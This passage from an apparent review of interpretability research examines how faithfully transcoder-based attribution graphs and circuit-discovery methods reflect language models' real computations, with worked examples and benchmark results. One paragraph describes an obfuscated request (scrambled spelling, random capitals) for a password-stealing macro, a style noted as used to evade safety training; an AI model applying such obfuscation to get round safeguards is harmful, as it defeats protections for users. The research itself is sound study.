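Pruning also lowers the replacement score, because Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add each removed feature's contribution to the error node at the same layer and position. They report GPT-2 figures for both unpruned and pruned graphs. One set of per-layer transcoders, each with an extra linear connection from input to output, left 22.6% of the variance unexplained and had a replacement score of 0.723. The team then trained these transcoders further to bring the whole replacement model's predictions closer to GPT-2's.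 This reduced the KL divergence between the two from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, to 0.705, and the unexplained variance hardly changed. So a replacement that behaves more like the model is not necessarily easier to trace. Lower reconstruction error does not guarantee easier tracing either. The extra linear connections reduced the error at a given level of sparsity, but on GPT-2 they usually made the replacement score worse, perhaps because they pass on errors from earlier layers.

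These averages hide how uneven the errors are. In one test, Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku, in scrambled spelling with random capitals, for an Office macro that steals passwords. Haiku refused. Features related to refusal are active where its answer begins, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph can't be traced back past them to show whether Haiku decoded the request and recognised malware or just reacted to the strange spelling. A transcoder is likely to do badly on text so unlike its training data, and people trying to get around a model's safety training often use this kind of text.

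Even for ordinary prompts, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the important circuits in many of their graphs of small open models, because the graphs contained too many error nodes.

Error nodes show where information is missing from the graph and how strongly it affects the output. An analyst can easily lose this information when turning the graph into a simple diagram. Ameisen and colleagues do not score their diagrams for how much they explain, because the diagrams often omit necessary but dull parts, such as features for "this is a math problem".

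### Features that stayed off

Leaving out inactive features keeps an attribution graph manageable, but a model's answer can depend on a feature being off. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found that in Haiku, features for well-known people and for questions with known answers suppress a group of "can't answer" features. When Haiku makes up an answer, part of the reason is that something kept the "can't answer" features off, but the default graph shows neither those features nor what suppressed them.

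An attribution graph includes only active features, so it leaves out inhibition strong enough to turn a feature off. Suppose the wording of a question adds 5 to the pre-activation of a "can't answer" feature, a familiar name subtracts 6, and the feature's threshold is 0. The total is −1, so the feature is off, and the graph contains neither the feature nor the edges into it. If the name had subtracted only 3, the feature would have been active at 2, and the graph would show a negative edge from the name.

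A researcher can add an inactive feature to the graph by hand, but must first know which one to add. Most of the millions of inactive features are off because they are unrelated to the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues narrow the search by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown people, such as Michael Jordan and "Michael Batkin", and looking for features that are active on at least one prompt in each pair. A "can't answer" feature that is active for Batkin but not for Jordan is a good candidate for a feature that Jordan's name switched off. The researcher can then add it to the Jordan graph and examine its incoming edges.

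To compare two prompts, the researcher must choose the right contrast in advance, which gives up some of attribution graphs' ability to reveal mechanisms nobody was looking for. The comparison also reveals only features whose activity differs between the prompts. If an instruction in both prompts keeps a feature off, the comparison will miss it.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest another search that needs no contrasting prompt, which is to switch off active features and see which inactive ones become active. Switching off one feature at a time can miss a feature that has two suppressors. In the example above, if two features each subtract 6, switching off one leaves the total at 5 − 6 = −1, and the "can't answer" feature stays off.

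Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues list finding important suppressive edges as an open question, because attribution graphs explain why a model did one thing but not why it didn't do another. Both scores cover only nodes in the graph, so the graph for Michael Jordan could score perfectly on both without containing a single "can't answer" feature.

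## When does a trace show steps that the model does not take?

The steps in a graph are those of the local replacement model, and the original model may reach the same output in another way. This problem is separate from gaps, since a graph with gaps can still be right about the steps it shows. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the replacement model to a model organism in biology. Findings about the replacement apply to the original model only where the two work alike.

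### Why an exact match proves little

The local replacement model matches the original on the prompt it was built for because the error vectors correct whatever the transcoder gets wrong. The match would be perfect even with a transcoder that always output zero, but completeness and the replacement score would then be low, because the error nodes would supply everything the transcoder was meant to output.

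The scores would not reveal a transcoder that computes the right values by the wrong mechanism. Suppose an MLP doubles its input, so that 3 becomes 6. A transcoder that adds 2 instead gives 5, and an error term of 1 makes up the difference. A transcoder that adds 3 gives 6 with no error, so it looks perfect. If the input then rises to 4, the original gives 8 but both local replacement models give 7, and only a change like this shows that the mechanisms differ.

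### A two-step circuit turned into one step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a study from 2026, demonstrates a particular way in which CLTs can get the steps wrong. The researchers set the weights of a tiny network by hand, so they knew exactly how it worked. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where every input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The network has two MLP layers and no attention. Layer 0 has four neurons:

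$$\begin{aligned} e &= \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), & f &= \text{ReLU}(b-a-1),\\ g &= \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), & h &= \text{ReLU}(d-c-1). \end{aligned}$$

Layer 1 has one neuron, which gives the answer:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

Take $a = 1$, $b = -1$, $c = -1$ and $d = 1$. Then

- $e = \text{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1$
- $f = \text{ReLU}(-1-1-1) = 0$
- $g = \text{ReLU}(-1-1-1) = 0$
- $h = \text{ReLU}(1+1-1) = 1$

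and $i = \text{ReLU}(1+0+0+1-1) = 1$, so the expression is true. If $c$ changes to 1, then $h$ drops to 0 and so does $i$. The inputs, the layer-0 values and the answer each have their own direction in the residual stream, so nothing overlaps.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it perfectly reconstructed the outputs of both layers using eight layer-0 features and no layer-1 features. Four of these features each correspond to one of the four inputs for which the expression is true. On the input above, only one feature is active. It writes the values of $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ through its layer-0 decoder and the value of $i$ through its layer-1 decoder. The other four features detect pairs of equal inputs and cancel the values that would be wrong for those pairs.

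It is easy to see how one feature can recognise a whole input. The expression

$$\text{ReLU}(a-b-c+d-3)$$

equals 1 on the input above and 0 on the other 15, because the four terms add up to 4 only if all of them are positive. Four such expressions, one for each true case, are enough to compute $i$ without using $e$, $f$, $g$ or $h$.

The CLT therefore shows the answer coming straight from the inputs, while the network computes it from the layer-0 neurons. If an intervention stops layer 1 from reading the layer-0 neurons, $i$ becomes $\text{ReLU}(0-1) = 0$, but the CLT still gives 1. Per-layer transcoders can't take this shortcut, because a layer-0 feature can't write to the output of layer 1. The ones in the study also reconstructed everything perfectly, and their layer-1 features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does.

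### Why the training loss rewards the shortcut

The sparsity penalty increases more when a new feature becomes active than when an active feature gains another decoder. It depends on the length of the vector formed by joining all of a feature's decoders. If a feature has $N$ decoders of length 1, this vector has length $\sqrt{N}$, while $N$ separate features with one such decoder each would have a total length of $N$.

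The tanh in the penalty widens the gap. With an activation of 1 and the constants $c$ and $\lambda$ also set to 1, the penalty is $\tanh(\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.89$ for one feature that writes to two layers and $2\tanh(1) \approx 1.52$ for two features that write to one layer each. Some CLTs keep only the $k$ most active features and have no such penalty, so additional decoders are not penalized.

A shortcut usually needs more features in total, because it replaces a general rule with many special cases. This does little to prevent shortcuts, since the penalty applies only to active features and a large CLT has millions of spare ones. However, a table for 16 inputs is unusually small. The researchers acknowledge that such tables may be impossible for the far more varied inputs of a language model, in which case a CLT would have to keep more of the real steps.

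Writing to later layers also has a legitimate use. In many models the vectors in the residual stream get much longer from layer to layer, so older information fades unless later layers amplify it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature for each round of amplification, while a CLT can combine these features into one. The shorter chain also makes the graph more robust, because a single missing feature in a chain stops the analyst from tracing further back.

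Ameisen and colleagues measure how much this shortens the paths by calculating the share of the prompt tokens' influence that reaches the output within one edge, two edges and so on. But on the Copenhagen prompt, the CLT removed more than repetition. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then features for the city and the country reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model also works this way, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

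An experimenter could test this by cutting the connection between two layers. The behaviour should largely survive if the later layer only amplifies a feature, but break if that layer needs the earlier layer's result to compute something new. Deleting a neuron is a poorer test because it doesn't distinguish these cases.

### Signs of the same problem in language models

No one knows the true circuits of a language model well enough to repeat the Boolean test on one, so the researchers looked for side effects of the shortcut. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 features per layer and roughly 12 to 15 of them active. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. The per-layer transcoders, trained jointly in the same way, had similar numbers of active features in every layer.

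The second comparison used existing transcoders for Gemma-2-2B and measured how much each layer's features contributed to the top output. The cumulative contribution grew steadily with depth for the per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from features in layers 0 and 1 for the cross-layer transcoder. In the study's first write-up, the number of prompts is given as 60 in the text and 45 in a figure caption.

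Neither result shows that the CLT skips steps, because combining an amplification chain into one early feature also shifts activity to early layers. The second measure also assigns everything a feature writes to the layer where the feature reads, so what an early CLT feature adds 20 layers later is counted at the early layer.

In one case of memorised text, Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or" in the MIT License, a standard software licence. The per-layer graph attributes the prediction to two groups of late features. One promotes forms of the word "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. This suggests that the model applies general grammar and adds a small memorised correction. In the CLT graph, the features for "sell" connect mostly to features in layers 0 and 1 that represent single tokens or are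 active almost everywhere, so the prediction looks like pure memorisation.

The researchers found no counterpart to the verb features in the CLT, even though these features aren't specific to the licence. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of 20 other texts with verb lists and in none of 20 control texts. Steering against them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The experiments make it likely that the model uses something like these features, but don't establish how it completes the real licence. The researchers concede that the CLT could be right and that the intermediate step could be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders.

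The abstract of the version listed for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, repeats the summary of the first write-up word for word. It still describes the evidence from language models as preliminary.

### Does it matter if the outputs are right?

One reader of the first write-up objected that a wrong mechanism matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested testing the toy network on inputs other than +1 and −1. The four expressions described above would fail such a test. With $a = 2$, $b = -1$ and $c = d = 1$, the network gives $e = 2$ and $i = 1$. The largest of the four expressions is $\text{ReLU}(2+1-3) = 0$, so the shortcut gives 0. The trained CLT may not fail on this input, but its training covered only 16 inputs and did nothing to make it accurate on others.

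The researchers replied that the test would be useful but did not accept it as a definition. Two programs could multiply all numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the school method, and no new input would distinguish them. The researchers also said they could not explain why CLTs fail on memorised sequences, where a lookup should be easiest.

Another reader pointed out that a single layer can compute this Boolean function, and asked why it matters if the CLT does so. The researchers answered that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and the original model used two steps. Their argument is the better one when people intend to act on the trace, because someone who wants to monitor or change an intermediate value needs to know whether later layers use it, even if a one-step computation would give the same outputs.

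### Per-layer transcoders can be wrong too

A per-layer transcoder has less freedom than a CLT, because it has to get from one layer's input to that layer's output in a single step. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows that this is still enough freedom to get the mechanism wrong. His toy model computes the absolute value of each input separately, using two neurons per input:

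$$y_j = \text{ReLU}(x_j) + \text{ReLU}(-x_j).$$

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs recovers these neurons almost exactly. Olah then repeated one point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that detects $p$ as a whole and writes $p$ as the output. This is sparser, because one active feature replaces three. But the original model does not treat $p$ specially, so the transcoder has memorised a point that the model did not.

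Suppose the new feature has the form $p \cdot \text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+x_3-2)$ and no other feature is active. At $p$ it gives the correct output, (1, 1, 1) in the first three places. If $x_1$ drops to 0.7, the correct output is (0.7, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.7, 0.7, 0.7) because it scales together three values that the original computes independently.

The Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, captures this difference. Olah added a penalty for the difference between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original MLP's, which basically solved the problem in the toy model. He asks readers to treat the work as preliminary and does not expect a perfect match to be the right goal for real models. If a model spreads a feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, much of the MLP's Jacobian reflects those other uses, and a good transcoder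 should leave that part out.

In a real model the match is poor. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a per-layer transcoder and the MLP in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with similar results in other layers. The features that closely track a single neuron reach this score by themselves, while all the others together reach only about 0.05. Olah's point about superposition makes it hard to say how far 0.3 is from a good score, but it doesn't easily explain why so many features contribute so little.

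The other features also depend heavily on the random weights that training starts from. When the team trained two transcoders with about a million features each from different starting weights, only about 22,000 features had a close match in the other transcoder, and around half of those tracked single neurons. It is doubtful that a feature that disappears after retraining represents a step in the original model. There is better evidence for the features that track neurons. In a test on addition in Llama-3.1-8B, removing their contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

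The same paper briefly examines two open CLTs and finds that the more a feature writes to later layers, the less it resembles any single neuron. The paper takes this as a preliminary sign that cross-layer connections are unfaithful. But the finding is also consistent with a legitimate use of the CLT, because a feature that combines the work of neurons in several layers would resemble each of them less.

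### How well do graphs predict the effects of interventions?

If the original model responds to a change as the graph predicts, the graph is more likely to show the right steps. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts this argument for the experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku switched its answer to "Sacramento". The original model produced that answer, so the test was at least partly independent of the replacement model.

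A feature that writes to several layers is difficult to remove without double counting. Suppose a feature adds 4 to the MLP output at layer 2, and the CLT also credits it with adding 2 at layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 produces that 2 because it reads the 4 from layer 2. If an experimenter subtracts 4 at layer 2 and runs the remaining layers, the 2 at layer 3 disappears too. Also subtracting 2 at layer 3 would remove the same contribution twice.

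Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. The experimenter chooses a range of layers, calculates the altered MLP outputs for that range from the original run, and holds them fixed. Layer 3 then loses exactly 2. After the last layer in the range, the model computes its MLP outputs normally, but attention patterns stay frozen throughout.

The result can depend strongly on where the range ends. Ending it early leaves out much of what the feature writes, and ending it late overwrites the downstream effects that the experiment is meant to detect. In the acronym example, the features for "Analytics" work mostly through "say DAG" and similar features in layer 13 and beyond. A range that covers all of these would block the path being tested.

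The team typically tries several end layers and uses the one with the largest effect, which makes the test lenient. If suppressing a feature lowers a logit by 0.1, 0.2, 1.5 or 0.3, depending on the end layer, only the 1.5 counts. This is recorded as a success for the graph, even if the graph also predicted sizeable effects at the other three layers. The team also usually changes whole groups of features and checks only the direction of the effect, sometimes after increasing the strength of the change. For example, suppressing "say _A" at the usual strength of −1 had little effect on the acronym, so they used −5.

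Two other tests are stricter. In the first, the team removed each feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the activations of later features changed. They fixed the patching range at the feature's own layer and the next two. The graph's influence scores and the measured effects had a Spearman correlation of 0.72. A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so the graphs are fairly good at predicting which effects are larger. The test doesn't show whether the predicted sizes are right. Influence also has no sign, so the test can't distinguish a feature that promotes another from one that suppresses it.

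The second test compares the whole local replacement model with the original model, 18L. The team made the same change to the activations in both models, with attention frozen, and compared the resulting changes in later layers. One layer after the intervention, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. An appendix gives a range of 0.6 to 0.8 for the cosine similarity. A cosine similarity of 0.8 means that the two changes point about 37 degrees apart. A prediction at that angle has an error of at least $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, whatever its length, so most of the error one layer after the intervention comes from the direction.

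The agreement gets much worse over further layers, especially in the size of the changes. The frozen normalisation may be responsible, because the original model rescales its vectors after an intervention and the local replacement model does not. Larger CLTs did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size, even though they reconstruct the activations better. Per-layer transcoders had similar cosine similarities. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but it then grew slightly faster in the largest ones.

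These results justify more confidence in a single edge than in a long path. CLTs therefore have an advantage, because their shorter paths have fewer places for errors to build up. But this advantage matters little if a path is short because the CLT has skipped a step that the model takes.

### A comparison with a known circuit

Researchers had worked out the circuits for some behaviours before CLTs existed, and Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* uses one of these circuits as a check. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 small should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in 2023 that several MLP neurons promote later years and suppress earlier ones, and that the cutoff depends on the starting year. Dunefsky and colleagues studied the same circuit with transcoders in 2024.

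Goodfire trained a CLT with 589,824 features and made a graph for the prompt with 1711. The team then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and calculated which years each important feature promotes. The features were clearly relevant to the task, but they did not behave like the neurons:

- One of the most influential features promotes years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it supports 62 even after 90.
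- Another is active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promotes numbers from just above 10 to about 30.
- A third is active only for the starting year 11.
- One feature promotes small numbers, which is the opposite of what the task requires.

The graph also contains a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text it is active before the second half of a contrast, such as "pros and cons".

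The narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison, as one would expect from the Boolean study. However, Goodfire chose the features from a single prompt, whereas the earlier study combined many, so features specialised for 11 had an advantage. Goodfire also calculated only each feature's direct contribution to the output and did not intervene on the features. Several narrow features might jointly implement a general comparison. The experiment shows that the CLT divides the task differently from the neurons, but not which division better predicts the effects of interventions.

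### Training for the right steps

The study of unfaithful CLTs proposes several changes to training. The penalty could use the length of each decoder separately, so that the penalty for ten decoders of equal length would be ten times the penalty for one, instead of about three times. Features could also write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the number of decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, which would also greatly reduce the compute needed for training. The limit would still allow shortcuts within each group of five layers. Training could also reward features whose activity follows that of actual neurons.

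The team had not tested these changes when it published them. Someone who had tried the separate penalty on Qwen 3 replied that it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers and made the penalty harder to tune.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* tested per-layer transcoders in which each feature's encoder started at the direction of a neuron instead of a random direction. After training, 92% of the encoders were still fairly close to a neuron, compared with 11% after a random start, and the transcoder reached the same loss faster. This ties features to real parts of the model, but much of the alignment was there before training, so it isn't evidence that training discovered the right mechanism.

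Matching the original model's internal activations is not enough either. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains sparse transcoders to reproduce how fine-tuning for reasoning changed a model's MLPs, and tests them by replacing only some of the fine-tuned model's layers. Without an extra training term called a bridging loss, the error in the internal activations stayed low, but the output diverged much more under partial replacement. With it, the output got steadily closer to the fine-tuned model's as more of the original layers were kept, which suggests that each replacement layer reproduces what the original layer does and does not depend on later ones to correct its errors.

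Bushnaq and colleagues use a related check for transcoders trained to match the model's final output. They evaluate each set of transcoders in three ways: with the original activations as input to every transcoder, with the errors of earlier transcoders included in the input, and with only one MLP replaced at a time. A set that copied every MLP exactly would get similar scores in all three. Large differences would show that some transcoders work only alongside the others they were trained with. Similar scores would still not prove that the steps are right, because Olah's transcoder could pass this check on its training data while treating $p$ as a special case.

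## How is a circuit's faithfulness tested, and do the tests agree?

Researchers usually test a circuit for a whole task by patching everything outside it and measuring how much of the model's performance remains. The score depends heavily on how they patch, and very different circuits can score equally well.

### The faithfulness score

Take the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, and a prompt that the model should continue with "Mary" and not "John". A common measure of performance here is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". With $m(M)$ for the difference in the full model and $m(C)$ for the difference when only the circuit still responds normally to the prompt,

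$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C)}{m(M)} \times 100\%.$$

Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a logit of 14 and "John" a logit of 10, a difference of 4. If the circuit gives them 13 and 9.5, the difference is 3.5 and the score is 87.5%. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their circuit.

A circuit with a difference of 5 would score 125%. This can happen if it leaves out heads that work against the right answer. Such a circuit does the task better than the model, so it is a worse copy of the model than one that scores 100%. If the difference were −1, in favour of "John", the score would be −25%.

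Later work often also subtracts $m(\varnothing)$, the logit difference that remains when everything is patched:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the patches come from a prompt with the two names swapped, the fully patched model might prefer "John" by 4. A circuit that prefers "Mary" by 2 then scores (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75%, although the simpler formula gives it 50%.

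### How the patch changes the score

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) demonstrated this problem in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They identified six choices an experimenter has to make, and no two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made all six the same way. They then changed several of these choices and rescored Wang and colleagues' circuit.

One choice in these tests is what value replaces a component's output. Zero removes all the information the component carries, including information that is the same on every prompt, while an average or a value resampled from another prompt removes only what varies. Zero is therefore better if the circuit should include whatever makes the model predict a name next, and an average is better if that is taken for granted. Resampling from prompts with three unrelated names gave lower scores than averaging over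 such prompts, but the difference was statistically significant only when the team patched whole nodes.

Patching a node changes the input to every later component that reads from it, while patching an edge changes the input to only one. Wang and colleagues described their circuit by its edges but tested it by patching nodes. Patching edges gave substantially higher scores. Also limiting the circuit to the token positions in the original claim gave a median score well over 100%. This is a serious problem for the circuit, because that version of the test matches the claim most closely.

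A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.6. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 1.8 / 2.05, or 88%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 600%, which average 337.5%. In Miller and colleagues' data, scoring each prompt first also gave much higher averages, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

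Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, consider most of these extreme values harmless. On one prompt that tests subject-verb agreement, a circuit with 31 edges missed the model's behaviour by 27%, while some larger circuits missed it by about 8,000%. Such values typically occur when the model has almost no preference, because calculating the score then involves dividing by a number close to zero. The absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on these prompts. In the invented example, the prompt with a score of 600% has a gap of 0.5, while the one with 75% has a gap of 1.

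This accounts for the outliers, but it doesn't explain why a median should depend on the patching method. Small gaps can also matter in practice. If the model scores the right word only 0.1 above another word, a gap of 0.5 in the wrong direction means the circuit scores the other word higher.

The patching method can even determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that computes what share of the characters so far are "x". Its weights were compiled from a short program using a tool called Tracr, so every step was known. One edge connects the input to an attention head that uses only the positions of the tokens. Positions are the same on every prompt, so resampling leaves them intact and the circuit doesn't need the edge, but it does need the edge under zero patching, which removes the positions. An earlier evaluation had compared circuits found by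 resampling with the correct circuit for zero patching, so it counted correct results as mistakes. When the reference circuit matched the patching method, ACDC and two other search methods recovered it perfectly.

### A shared benchmark

Benchmarks deal with this problem by fixing the choices for everyone. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), uses four tasks and four open models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks are Wang and colleagues' name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. Every prompt comes with a fixed counterfactual prompt that supplies the patches. Researchers search for circuits on public data, and the benchmark scores those circuits on a private test set.

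The benchmark evaluates search methods over a range of circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges upwards. If $C_k$ is the circuit that a method finds when it may keep a share $k$ of the edges, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\, dk.$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task well. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave like the model. A method whose circuits have $f = 1.2$ at practically every size gets a CPR of 1.2 and a CMD of 0.2. If they have $f = 0.9$ instead, the method gets a CPR of 0.9, which is worse, and a CMD of 0.1, which is better.

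A follow-up competition in 2025 drew eight circuit-finding methods from three teams. These are some of the CMD scores that Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report for the new methods and the earlier baselines:

| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Colours, Llama 3.1 8B | Hard science, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
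| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP with integrated gradients over the inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Average of four methods | 0.03 | 0.02 | no result | no result |
| Unstable edges removed, selection optimised | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | no result |
| Scores for whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | no result | no result |

There is little room for improvement on the name task, but the science questions are still difficult. No method is best for every model and task. The method in the fifth row resamples the training data and drops edges whose scores switch between positive and negative. It gave the best result for Qwen on names, but by far the worst of the real methods for Llama on colours.

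Averaging four methods gave the highest CPR for GPT-2 on the names task, 2.43. This means that, on average across circuit sizes, the resulting circuits prefer the right name more than twice as strongly as the full model does, so a high CPR doesn't show that a circuit is faithful.

All of these tests patch with counterfactual values, and search methods that use the same kind of patch have an advantage. A good CMD therefore doesn't guarantee that a circuit would do well if the patches used zeros or averages instead.

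### Models with a known circuit

Even a perfect faithfulness score shows only that a circuit behaves like the model under one kind of patch, and another circuit might do so too. To check whether a method finds the right edges, researchers need a model whose circuit they already know.

Mueller and colleagues trained such a model for the name task. They measured how well each method ranks edges with AUROC, the probability that a random edge in the circuit scores higher than a random edge outside it. Perfect ranking gives 1, and guessing gives about 0.5. The best method, a version of EAP with integrated gradients over activations, reached 0.81. Patching every edge separately and measuring the exact effect reached only 0.28, even though it had one of the best CMD scores for GPT-2 on the same task, 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that measuring edges one at a time may not predict what happens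 when many are patched together. They also had to use fewer examples for this method because it is slow.

The two kinds of test disagree about other methods too. EAP with average values has an AUROC of 0.78 on the built model and a CMD of 0.29 on GPT-2. EAP with integrated gradients over the inputs has a lower AUROC, 0.71, but a much better CMD, 0.03. Perhaps the built model is too unlike GPT-2, or perhaps circuits can reproduce GPT-2's behaviour without containing the right edges. These results can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knows the right edges in GPT-2.

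Researchers can also use known circuits to train a network to find circuits. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph, on models with known circuits and then applied it to models outside its training set. Each case starts with a short program that Tracr compiles into a transformer. The team then trains a second transformer to do the same computation with weights more like an ordinary model's. On 16 held-out cases, the network had a median AUROC of 0.946, or 0.926 when the team removed all of this message passing. A rival method fitted to each case separately reached 0.950, so learning from other models' circuits gave no clear advantage in accuracy.

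A method for finding circuits can have a high AUROC even when most of the edges it selects are wrong. Suppose 20 of a model's 1,000 edges belong to the circuit. If a threshold keeps 18 of them and 5% of the other 980, then 49 of the 67 selected edges, almost three quarters, are wrong.

Tan and Maynard's team limit their conclusions to these partly artificial models. They know of no established way to obtain unique or provably correct circuits for real transformers. Researchers who use a network that learns from built models would therefore have to trust its results on trained models without checking them directly.

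*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) uses statistical tests to check whether six published circuits preserve the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is free of unnecessary parts. The circuits that researchers had hard-coded into a model matched this ideal, while those found in trained transformers matched it to varying degrees. If a search method fails on a hard-coded model, that is therefore good evidence against the method, but success shows only that it can find a circuit that matches the ideal when there is one.

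### How much circuits change with data and settings

A search that finds a real mechanism should give roughly the same circuit when researchers repeat it on similar data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this with GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with replacement, and repeated the whole search on each. To compare two circuits with edge sets $E_1$ and $E_2$, they used the Jaccard index:

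$$J = \frac{\lvert E_1 \cap E_2 \rvert}{\lvert E_1 \cup E_2 \rvert}.$$

The average index was 0.56. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges. Besides being unstable, the circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts on average.

Settings could matter even more. For the task of continuing "from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, two versions of the same search on Llama gave circuits with 28 and 10 edges and a Jaccard index of 0.086, which means they shared three edges. The versions differed in whether they summed the scores over prompts or took the median, and in whether they patched with averages or with values from a corrupted prompt. The two circuits disagreed with the model on 19% and 20% of prompts, so their error rates give no reason to prefer either.

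Part of the variation reflects real differences in edge effects across prompts. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. Gradient estimates varied more, with a standard deviation often above the mean. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index is at least 0.8 over 100 or more resamples.

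Better estimates can reduce the added noise. Integrated gradients give each of the $K$ steps between the corrupted prompt and the original the same weight. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation $a$ actually moves in that step:

$$\text{IG} = \frac{a^K - a^0}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}, \qquad \text{CEAP} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big),$$

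where $M$ is the measure of the behaviour. Suppose the activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps and rises to 2 in the second, while the gradient is 3 in the first step and 1 in the second. Integrated gradients give 2 × (3 + 1) / 2 = 4. CEAP gives 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, because the large gradient applied only while the activation wasn't moving. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia models, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much with CEAP as with integrated gradients, and often more.

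Some differences between circuits come from the model itself, so no estimator can remove them. Wu and colleagues made a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits overlapping substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the task can be phrased in unlimited ways.

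Other evidence is less discouraging. Méloux and colleagues report an average Jaccard index of 0.80 after paraphrasing, higher than after resampling. Their average leaves out subject-verb agreement, but that can't fully explain the difference from Wu and colleagues, who also found separate circuits for different templates on the other two tasks. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the name circuit on prompts that violate the assumptions of its supposed algorithm, and concluded that circuits may be more flexible and general than researchers had thought. This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' result, since an old circuit may still work on a new template even if a fresh search would select different edges.

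Training with sparse weights does not clearly solve the problem. In Gao and colleagues' models, circuits for different templates of the quotation task overlapped more as the models became sparser, but so did circuits for different tasks. The models may be reusing the same few parts across tasks.

### Many explanations that pass

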